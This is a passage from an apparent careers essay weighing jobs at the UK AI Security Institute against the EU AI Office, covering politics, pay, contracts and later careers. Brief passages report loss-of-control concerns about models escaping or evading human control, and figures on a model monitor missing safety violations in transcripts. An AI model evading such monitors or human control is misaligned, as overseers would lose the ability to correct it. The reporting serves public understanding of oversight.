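Loss of control stayed on the institute's agenda, although it could easily have been dropped too, since a model that escapes by itself involves no terrorist or criminal. In a 2025 letter about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. AISI still lists autonomous systems among its research priorities.

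The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100 technical staff. Most of that growth came while the government was losing interest in regulation.

So the effect on a post depended on its subject. A researcher who wanted to study discrimination by AI systems could no longer do that work for this employer. In 2026 the human rights committee called such discrimination a serious risk and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. Someone testing whether models help with biological weapons probably gained, because Kyle also announced closer work with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory, whose staff can act on a finding. The new name seems to have changed little for work on loss of control.

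### The return of attention under Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with other priorities: the cost of living, power for the regions and social care (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). But he also brought Narayan into the Cabinet as AI minister (Koopman, 2026, *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet*).

At first the reorganisation got in the way. In September ministers admitted that parts of the abolished technology department had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit it to any of them. Two weeks later Breese's *UK wants to lead the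 world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

It announced its first real package on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that the White House had stopped blocking AISI's access to new models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the measures:

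- Government teams would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in public computer systems. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000.
- Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control.
- They would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
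- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents.

Much of this was only a promise to consider action. Narayan told companies not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, but none of the measures would let the government stop them. Still, the unfinished plans give officials an opportunity, because someone has to complete them. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that the success of compulsory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Ministers rarely write such definitions themselves. A British official who understands how AI agents fail could probably do more in these months than in the whole of 2025.

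### The missing power to see a model

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is that nobody in government has a legal right of access to a model. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't oblige a company to act if AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does.

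Access alone would not solve this last problem. The committee also found that the government has no power to restrict or halt a release, and it wanted controls on how companies use models internally. With all these powers, AISI's testers, or whoever else held them, would be much more like the case teams in Brussels. They could insist on seeing a model that its developer would rather not show. But the job might also become more adversarial, and companies might stop volunteering things that the law didn't require.

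Twelve days later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had a chance to press the point when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. By then Burnham had a letter from AISI to read out.

### The directors' letter and the government's answer

In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They saw evidence that this was speeding up development but were highly uncertain how far it would go. They also said they believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham quoted this passage to MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

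Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes blunter passages from De Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Faisal also reports that when AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it was also shown the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. This is worrying if companies plan to have AI systems supervise one another.

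All of this concerns loss of control, the subject that AISI might have dropped after it was renamed in 2025. If AISI had narrowed its work to terrorists and hackers, its directors would have had much less to tell the prime minister.

The government responded on 30 November, when Burnham published the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Britain will seek an agreement on these, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 group of large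 economies in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

The Budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't include a figure for AISI's share.

The directors' letter probably didn't change the prime minister's mind by itself, though it did supply the wording for his new position. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. The National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham told MPs that the new position came from AISI, the companies and other leaders. The staff now writing the standards for Miami may have more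 influence than the directors did, since other governments could adopt their text.

On 6 December, a week after Burnham's announcement, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, showed its limits by rejecting a law that would require independent testing of frontier models. He argued that such a law, if Britain passed it alone, could restrict access to technology from abroad (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The headline of Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) summarises his position.

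Reynolds has a point, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU and a company would lose less by leaving it. But the EU has such powers, and the big American developers still sell there. Goodwill hasn't guaranteed access either, as AISI found in September. A British law wouldn't have overridden the US government, but it might have made it harder for a company to comply quietly with the White House's request.

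The prime minister's new interest in AI safety has not revived the frontier AI bill. Officials working on incident reporting or the G20 standards have ministers' support, but those who want to give AISI a legal right to see models are backed by a committee of MPs and opposed by the business secretary.

### Why the Digital Omnibus spared frontier AI

EU priorities began to shift in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that partly blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law on who pays when AI causes damage. That July, the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked it to pause the AI Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which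 took effect in July 2026 and postponed a large part of the Act.

The EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. Companies that supply AI for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing now have until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. The deadline for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule.

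The difference arose partly because the European standards bodies hadn't finished the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow for high-risk systems. The makers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice, and their duties had applied for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Politics probably helped too. Many European manufacturers and banks would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, whereas the frontier rules mostly affect a few American companies. Sparing those companies would have pleased the US government but done little for European competitiveness.

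The Omnibus was meant to simplify regulation, but it also strengthened the AI Office by giving it more to supervise. With some exceptions, the office is now responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained its model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Without this change, authorities in 27 countries might have examined the same chatbot separately.

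On paper, the competitiveness agenda took nothing away from engineers in the AI Office's safety unit, and they can now trace a problem from a model into the product that people use. The danger is that the office's work will grow faster than its staff, leaving lawyers who also have to deal with chatbots and search engines with less time for a case about how a company contains its models. National officials who took jobs in 2025 to supervise high-risk systems fared worse, because they may have to wait until the end of 2027 for the main duties to apply.

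Political will is harder to judge in Brussels than in London, because the Commission has neither abandoned the frontier AI rules nor yet used its strongest powers. AISI now has money and a prime minister's attention, the AI Office has legal powers, and each largely lacks what the other has.

### Do the swings count against these jobs?

Geoffrey Irving was at AISI for much of this period. In *Reflections on AISI*, written after AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026, Irving recalls joining because government had great scope to find safe and beneficial things to do about AI. That scope seemed to shrink over the following years, but "recently it has expanded enormously", and Irving concludes that working in government now looks more promising. Irving also found that AISI gained more freedom inside government as it produced results, so some of the improvement may outlast the current prime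 minister.

The best argument for staying through the lean years is that they ended with little warning. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Nobody can recruit and vet a team in six days. *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, argues more generally that the government can't manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the right skills.

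But this is partly hindsight. Someone considering the same question in the summer of 2025 would have seen no bill and a government keen on growth, and could not have known that attention would return within about a year. Some people presumably gave up waiting for the bill and left, and essays about how well it turned out leave out their experience.

Suppose, for illustration, that an official's lead over the next-best candidate, p − q, is half a percentage point in a quiet year and four points in a busy one. Over three quiet years and one busy year, someone who stays throughout gets 5.5 points, while someone who leaves just before the busy year gets 1.5. Someone who works elsewhere until attention returns, then loses half the busy year to recruitment, vetting and learning the job, gets two points, plus whatever they achieved in the three years outside. Staying is worth a lot if the busy year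 comes while the official is still there. Otherwise, the case for staying depends on what the official achieves in the quiet years.

Whether changing political priorities affect a job's impact depends on the work. AISI's testers found flaws that companies fixed in 2025, and they didn't need a minister who cared about AI safety to do so. Neither does an engineer improving AISI's free testing software. An official drafting a bill needs political support at the right moment, so most of the risk from a change of government falls on that official. This is a reason to prefer technical jobs, or policy jobs with several possible uses, over a job that depends on a single promised law.

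Waiting outside government is also less of a disadvantage for some people than for others. A well-known researcher can often join near the top when political attention returns, as Irving did when AISI was new. An ordinary policy official who arrives late has to learn which department must agree to a clause and who can block it, and by then the decision may have been made. Officials therefore have more reason to join early, even though they also suffer more in the years when attention is low.

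Political interest is unusually high now, but it could fall again if the Manchester Compact fails or another crisis takes priority. Anyone applying to AISI should therefore ask what the job would still achieve if ministers lost interest next year. People with short timelines may care less about this, because for them this period of attention may be the only one that matters.

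## How large are the costs in pay, promotion and job security?

A machine learning engineer who chooses the AI Office or AISI over a frontier AI company probably gives up about £100,000 a year after tax, and perhaps several times that. A lawyer or policy specialist may give up little or nothing. The AI Office's newest enforcement posts don't offer the lifelong security that EU jobs are known for.

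### What each employer pays

The AI Office pays contract agents on a fixed scale. Technology specialists and legal officers are both in function group IV, where basic pay runs from €4,449 to €9,335 a month, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025). Starting grade depends on experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) lists grade 13 for people with less than five years' experience, grade 14 for five to 17 years, and grade 16 for more than 17. The guide by euemployment.eu (2026) gives the same thresholds for contract agents in general. An engineer who has trained frontier models therefore starts on the same grade as a project manager with the same number of years' experience.

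Permanent officials start on €6,153 a month at AD5, the graduate entry grade, which is 22% more than a contract agent with ten years' experience gets at the bottom of grade 14. The temporary agent post that the regulation and compliance unit advertised in 2025 could pay even more, because its grades went up to AD12, which starts at €14,604 a month. Experienced specialists who want to work in Brussels may find temporary agent posts worth looking out for.

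The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays on its own scale. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) offers between £65,000 and £145,000 across five levels. Each salary consists of base pay and a "technical allowance", which at level 5 adds £43,380 to £53,380 to a base of £61,620. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, or about £17,900 a year at that level. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers the same pay for a job that requires no machine learning research, so the allowance isn't only for researchers and engineers. Staff in AISI's more conventional policy posts may not get it.

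The base figures look like normal civil service pay for the corresponding grades. If so, an ordinary policy official with similar responsibilities earns roughly £62,000, while the engineer at AISI earns about £110,000. Senior managers can earn more than either. For example, a Cabinet Office director post promoting the use of AI across government pays up to £163,000, which is more than the top of AISI's advertised scale for engineers (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

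AI companies pay far more than any of these employers. According to Transformer, technical staff at the top companies can easily get pay packages of $1 million or more. At the time of that report, the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000.

Nonprofit pay varies too much for one figure to represent it. The Talos Network's mid-career programme in European AI policy pays €5,000 a month, almost exactly the basic pay of a contract agent at grade 14. The contract agent may also get allowances and pays much lower tax than most people in Belgium, so the government job can easily pay more. But a research nonprofit in San Francisco that competes with AI companies for engineers may pay much more than either government. Transformer calls the AI Office's salaries decent by academic standards, and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara told it that they would be considered good in almost any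 sector other than AI.

### One engineer's choice

Suppose a single engineer with eight years' experience and no children would have to move to Brussels from another EU country. The AI Office would probably offer grade 14, with basic pay of €5,034 a month. People who move to Belgium for the job usually get an expatriation allowance of 16%, which brings the total to €5,840 a month, or about €70,100 a year.

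EU staff pay tax on their salaries to the EU instead of to a national government. *Remuneration* (2025), a pay sheet from the EU agency Fusion for Energy, gives examples of take-home pay for grade 13. Scaling these up suggests that the engineer would pay only about €420 a month in tax and insurance. Pension contributions take another €710, at a rate that rose from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary in July 2026, according to Union Syndicale's *US Flash July 2026* (2026). That leaves the engineer about €4,700 a month.

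Suppose AISI offers the same engineer £110,000, the middle of level 5, and an AI company in London offers £300,000 in salary and shares. The company's figure is invented and well below the seven-figure packages. The table converts euros at €1.15 to the pound and uses English tax rates for the British jobs. The after-tax figures also deduct social insurance, but not the employee's own pension contributions.

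| Job | Before tax | After tax | Yearly sacrifice compared with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, grade 14 with expatriation allowance | £60,900 | £56,500 | £114,300 |
| AISI, middle of level 5 | £110,000 | £72,400 | £98,400 |
| Ordinary British official on AISI's level 5 base pay | £61,600 | £46,300 | £124,500 |
| AI company (invented offer) | £300,000 | £170,800 | – |

Over six years, the longest a contract agent can stay, the AI Office job would cost the engineer nearly £700,000. Compared with a package worth $1 million a year, either government job would cost more than £330,000 a year. But much of such a package is usually in shares, which the engineer may not be able to sell for years and which may lose value.

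The pay gap between the two government employers is much smaller after accounting for tax and living costs. AISI's advertised salary is 81% higher than the AI Office's before tax but only 28% higher after tax. The EU also adjusts pay and pensions for local prices, using a coefficient of 123 for the United Kingdom and 100 for Brussels. On that measure, AISI's after-tax pay of £72,400 buys about as much as £58,900 would in Brussels, slightly more than the AI Office's £56,500. London is probably more expensive than the British average.

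Family circumstances can reverse the order. Fusion for Energy's examples imply that someone with one child takes home about €1,100 a month more in Brussels, because of family allowances and lower tax. But a Belgian engineer who already lives there would usually not get the expatriation allowance, worth about €9,700 a year. The European pay scale in this example dates from July 2025, and Union Syndicale expects a rise of more than 3%, backdated to July 2026.

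Low pay has one advantage for the engineer. It keeps some strong candidates away, which lowers q in the formula. The people who take the biggest pay cuts may therefore be the hardest to replace, though they also save less money.

### One-year contracts in Brussels

The AI Office posts planned for 2027 begin with one-year contracts, which the European Commission can extend to six years in total. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal officer in the regulation and compliance unit, sets a nine-month probationary period. Someone on a first contract could therefore finish probation with three months left. Renewal depends on "the interest of the service", so the employee has no right to it.

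The Commission reserves open-ended contracts for contract agents in certain offices, agencies, delegations and representations. Despite its name, the AI Office is a directorate inside an ordinary Commission department, and its advertised posts fall under the six-year limit. Staff who want to stay longer would have to find another type of post, for example by passing a competition for permanent officials. The odds in the general competition are very low, as the Commission staff's appeal showed.

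The 2027 posts also depend on funding. The European Parliament gave the year's budget its final approval in late November (The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, 2026), which removes one obstacle. But the Commission has reserved the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment, and the call also refers to the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission's proposal for that budget asked for 2,500 additional full-time staff across the EU authorities in the first three years, citing shortages of AI and IT specialists (heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*). If governments refuse this request, a contract agent hired in 2027 could be looking for a new job well before 2033.

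The EU increasingly relies on fixed-term staff, who made up 28% of its workforce in 2019 and 34% in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. Only a minority of them can get an open-ended contract. The European Court of Auditors is concerned that this can disrupt the institutions' work, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*. The concern applies strongly to the AI Office, because an investigation of a frontier company may take years and the engineer who found the original problem might leave before the Commission reaches a decision.

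How much a one-year contract matters depends on the employee's other options. A machine learning engineer can probably find another job within months, so the short contract is mostly an inconvenience. It is a more serious risk for a paralegal who has moved a family to Brussels, and for anyone leaving a permanent post in a national ministry. The ministry may grant its employee unpaid leave, which would remove most of that person's risk.

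British civil servants usually have permanent jobs, but some staff at AISI don't, including at least one in a senior role. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment, approved for 24 months.

### Pay rises and promotion

Contract agents get small rises for staying. EU Jobs Aggregator's *EU Career Grades* says that staff move up a step within their grade every two years. For someone who starts at the bottom of grade 14, two steps would add about €210 a month (4%) after four years, on top of the annual adjustments that everyone gets. An engineer who becomes far more useful in that time might get no further rise for it.

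Permanent officials can also expect merit-based promotion to a higher grade, typically every three to five years. The first step of AD6 pays about €800 a month more than the first step of AD5. But at the Council of the EU, the staff union Union Syndicale complains that appraisals and promotions lack transparency, fairness and predictability. It also won a court case over a practice that had cut the number of promotions available. The Council is a different institution from the Commission, though both apply the same Staff Regulations.

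In the British civil service, officials seldom get a large pay rise unless they change grade or post. Many used to move up a pay range automatically each year, but the government ended most of these rises in the mid-2010s. Since then, someone who stays in the same job has generally received only the annual pay award, however much they have learned. The easiest way to get a large rise is to win a more senior post, which may well be in another team or on another subject. This encourages people to leave just as they become good at the work. It is a particular problem for AI policy, where an official may need a year or two to understand what the technical staff are telling them.

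AISI's scale is more flexible. Levels 6 and 7, the top two, have the same base pay of £74,605, but the allowance is at least £10,000 higher at level 7. An excellent researcher can apparently get that last rise without moving to a higher civil service grade. However, AISI's scale stops at £145,000, while someone in a similar role at an AI company can keep getting shares.

Slow promotion also costs more to people with short timelines, who can't count on being senior before the most important decisions.

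### How AISI got permission to hire differently

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission enforces this. In 2024, AISI told the Commission that it was competing for people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what happened next.

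The law allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI's parent department argued that it had to set up the team quickly and couldn't find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The regulator agreed to try "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people within agreed limits without holding an open competition for each post. The limits covered the type of job and how AISI assessed candidates, who still had several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on its appointments, and the regulator later let it make more of them. Other government bodies can now use the same approach.

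These approvals covered only recruitment, so AISI needed a separate arrangement to offer salaries outside the government's usual framework for technology staff. Exceptions are also meant to last for a fixed period, which helps explain the 24-month appointment of the head of testing. A faster offer may come with a shorter contract, so applicants have reason to ask which route a job uses.

The regulator doesn't say how long AISI now takes to hire someone, but a week seems unlikely for most people. The advert for the programme manager role lists a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews, and the successful candidate then needs security clearance.

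### What slow hiring has cost the AI Office

Hiring at the AI Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer in 2025 that some potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited, but nobody has published a count. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI that year, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the office.

Nationality makes the search harder. Only EU citizens can apply, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 member states. The 2026 legal officer notice "strongly" encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, though recruitment is to be on merit and no posts are reserved. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that even if the office could hire more people, it would have very few AI specialists with European nationality to choose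 from.

The clearest drawback was in senior hiring. The Commission set up the AI Office in June 2024 but didn't appoint a head of its safety unit until December 2025, about 18 months later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the new head had two decades of experience in digital policy.

The lead scientific adviser took even longer to appoint. The Commission first looked inside the EU institutions and found nobody suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. It then accepted outside applications until December 2024, but the post was still vacant a year later. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment as the office was beginning to enforce the Act's key provisions. Abate researches verification,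 which means rigorously checking that a system will behave as its designers intend.

Both posts are therefore filled now, but they were empty while outside experts and the Commission were finishing the Code of Practice in 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the adviser was supposed to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, especially model testing. The safety unit had capable researchers by then, so the work didn't stop. But a junior specialist who disagreed with the lawyers or a company had no senior scientist in the office to back them up.

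The British institute shows that a government can hire faster. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* notes that, within three months of its founding, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier AI companies. Its advantages over the AI Office included more money and the freedom to hire from almost any country. The AI Office can't copy all of this without changes to EU staff rules, but it could answer applicants sooner.

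Applicants should expect to wait. The Commission stopped taking applications for the 2027 posts on 8 September 2026 and could fill them at any time during the following year. It keeps the applications in a database and searches it when a vacancy comes up. Candidates may then have to take multiple-choice tests before an interview, and neither guarantees an offer. According to the legal officer notice, only people selected for an interview will hear back. It would be unwise to resign from another job, or turn one down, because of such an application.

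### Publishing and speaking in public

Officials in both places give up some freedom to speak. Under Article 17a of the EU's Staff Regulations, staff who want to publish anything about the Union's work must tell their institution first. The institution has 30 working days to object, and to do so it must show that publication could seriously harm the Union's interests. It would probably allow a general paper on how to test models, but almost certainly not an article about a company under investigation, because staff must also keep such information confidential.

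British civil servants need permission to publish anything that draws on their official work, and they have to stay politically impartial. In its job adverts, AISI promises opportunities to publish and to collaborate with outsiders, and its researchers do publish a good deal, but they can't count on being able to publish any particular project. Someone might spend months testing an unreleased model and have nothing they can show anyone outside government.

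The restriction is hardest on people who want to argue for a policy. When Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing of frontier models, a nonprofit researcher could have published a reply the same day, but an AISI researcher who disagreed could only argue internally. Even AISI's directors needed the prime minister to publish their letter warning about AI advancing faster than human oversight.

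Joining a government limits what people can say publicly, but this loss is much smaller for those who would otherwise work at an AI company. Companies also expect their staff to protect confidential information, and an engineer who publicly attacks an employer's safety policy may not keep the job for long. People whose main strength is public writing or campaigning have the most to lose by joining a government, and should probably prefer a nonprofit.

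### How much bureaucracy to expect

Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that government friction there had "in many ways reduced over time". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Both were among its leaders, and a research director can get an obstacle removed more easily than a new engineer can. But AISI's hiring exceptions and separate pay scale support their accounts, since a conventional government team would have neither.

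AISI's programme managers also take on some administration so that researchers can spend their time "on the work, not logistics", according to the job advert. This helps researchers, but it means other AISI staff spend much of the week dealing with the rest of government.

Staff of the AI Office have published much less about their daily work. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the office little room to attract people from industry. Managers also can't simply raise an engineer's salary to match a better offer elsewhere. The rules may change, because the Commission is reviewing its organisation. According to the European Commission's *Large-scale review*, an outside group delivered its final report on the future of the Commission's civil service in October 2026. Union Syndicale fears that a reform of the Staff Regulations, combined with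 a tight long-term budget, would leave staff worse off.

AISI's freedoms aren't entirely secure either. The regulator granted the hiring exceptions to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham has since broken up. AISI kept its higher pay when it moved to the Cabinet Office, at least at first, as the programme manager's job was still open at the end of August on the same pay scale.

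## What skills, contacts and later jobs do these posts lead to?

Some of the value of a government job comes after it ends. People who worked at AISI have gone on to found a research organisation, run a foundation and advise a prime minister. The AI Office is younger, and most of the publicly known job moves so far are of people joining it rather than leaving, so its value for a later career is harder to judge.

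### What each job teaches

Testing models is probably the most portable skill. A tester learns to design tasks that measure dangerous abilities and to notice when a low score is misleading. AI companies, nonprofits such as METR and other governments' institutes all need people who can do this. AISI's testers also see unreleased models from several companies, whereas a company's engineers mostly see their employer's. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that AISI and the AI Office have overlapping mandates, so a tester could move between them and do similar work.

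GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that restrictive vetting can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. Foreign researchers at AISI may therefore leave with fewer contacts in the security services than their British colleagues.

Investigators at the AI Office learn to find gaps in a company's documents, ask questions the company can't dodge, and keep evidence that will stand up in court. The Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff, according to Fortune (2026), so some officials will have to question engineers who know far more about a model than they do. Competition authorities want people with these skills, and so do law firms that advise AI companies. Nobody has yet completed a case against a frontier company under the AI Act, so the people who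 work on the first ones will have experience that very few others have.

Under the EU's Staff Regulations, former officials must tell their institution about any job they take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid it or attach conditions if the job relates to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests. Contract agents may want to ask how far this applies to them before they join.

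Some of the skill of drafting rules transfers to other jobs. Someone who can define "serious incident" so that companies can't avoid reporting one could do the same for another government or for a nonprofit that proposes laws. Knowing which Commission departments have to approve a draft is of little use in other jobs, except lobbying.

People who brief ministers learn to explain a technical result on one page, which is useful in most jobs. The trust they build with a minister is less durable, because ministers change posts. In the 2025 reshuffle, Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for AISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. An official who had spent a year winning Kyle's trust would have had to start again with Kendall. Narayan joined the Cabinet the following summer, so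 any official who got on well with him was lucky to gain a more senior contact.

Officials who negotiate with other governments learn what those governments will accept and get to know their counterparts. These contacts can lead to jobs abroad. Transformer reported that Britain and the United States agreed in 2025 to exchange staff between their AI institutes. International organisations and companies' government affairs teams also want people who know how several governments work.

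### Where people have gone

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI and became its chief scientist. Irving moved back to California in 2026 for family reasons and there co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Resolution's launch post, the founders include two other AISI researchers, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of AISI's Alignment Team are joining. Resolution aims to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

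Working in government also changed Irving's mind about where safety research can happen. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls assuming that most of the important work would fit better inside an AI company. Irving now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames groupthink in the companies, which someone who had stayed at DeepMind might not have noticed.

Jade Leung moved in the other direction, from research and industry towards the centre of government. Leung helped to found and lead GovAI (GovAI, *Jade Leung*) and worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). Leung then became AISI's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 took on a second role as the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*). Leung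 is now AISI's vice-chair.

Non-technical staff have done well too. Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, became interim director general for AI in its parent department. Brigit Goebelbecker spent two years on AISI's strategy before becoming chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, in October 2026. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) describes that work as setting priorities and building an organisation that could deliver them while AISI grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Almost any expanding nonprofit needs these skills. Tom Reed, who mostly worked on pre-deployment testing at AISI, went to GovAI and now hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast.

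A few people have moved between London and Brussels, including at least two who left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz, who has a background in biology, moved from AISI to the AI Office. CPDP's conference profile, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, lists the title Lead of AI Safety.

Public information about the AI Office mostly covers what staff did before they joined. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller came from Google, according to Transformer. Luca Massarelli worked in national cyber defence before joining on loan from a member state, as a seconded national expert (European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*). Sabrina Küspert worked at a consultancy and a German think tank, then helped negotiate the AI Act as a seconded expert for the Commission, and now helps implement it (Bennett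 School's *Sabrina Küspert*).

This list makes government jobs look better than they are, because nonprofits announce new chief executives but nobody announces that a researcher gave up after eight months. AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, and the list includes only a handful of its current and former employees. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) calls Rumman Chowdhury's early departure from AISI a notable loss without explaining it. First-hand accounts from people who left either institution disappointed are hard to find. There may be few such people, or they may keep quiet because they need references and have a duty of confidentiality. GovInsider reports that rigid promotion structures in Britain can cause frustration, so some people have probably left for that reason.

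The list also doesn't show that government jobs caused these successes. Leung had already led governance work at OpenAI and would probably have had an influential career anyway. A fair test would compare people who joined AISI with similar people who turned down jobs there, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Who benefits from an official's contacts

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic shows how much companies value contacts in government. He helped build the taskforce that became AISI and was the prime minister's AI adviser until the summer of 2025. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. A critical openDemocracy article claims that Anthropic was getting a lobbyist with the phone number of every senior politician and official who matters.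 Former prime minister Rishi Sunak has also taken a role at Anthropic, and former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI.

Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. But Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argues that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. In the formula, such a move could raise both the person's career capital, C, and the expected harm, H. A former official might persuade a company to take a regulator's concerns seriously, or help it weaken a rule. An outsider usually can't tell which, so it's a mistake to count every prestigious next job in favour of the first one.

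Ordinary staff face the same problem on a smaller scale, because a tester who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to annoy it now.

### Does experience in Brussels help elsewhere?

People who recommend Brussels for its career capital mainly argue that EU jobs are hard to get, so having one shows ability, and that an official quickly makes contacts because companies, academics and campaigners all want to influence EU policy.

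Both arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence that AI Office experience leads to influence outside European governments. The two people who moved to AISI show that another government valued their skills, though for similar work. The office's first investigators have hardly had time to leave. Companies that sell models in Europe and nonprofits that campaign for stricter enforcement will probably both want people who know how the office interprets the Code of Practice and what makes it suspicious.

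This experience is probably worth much less in Washington. Most federal jobs are closed to Europeans, and an American think tank would be more interested in someone who knew Congress. Work on model testing would be the exception, because a good test is equally useful in Europe and the US.

### Do technical skills fade in government?

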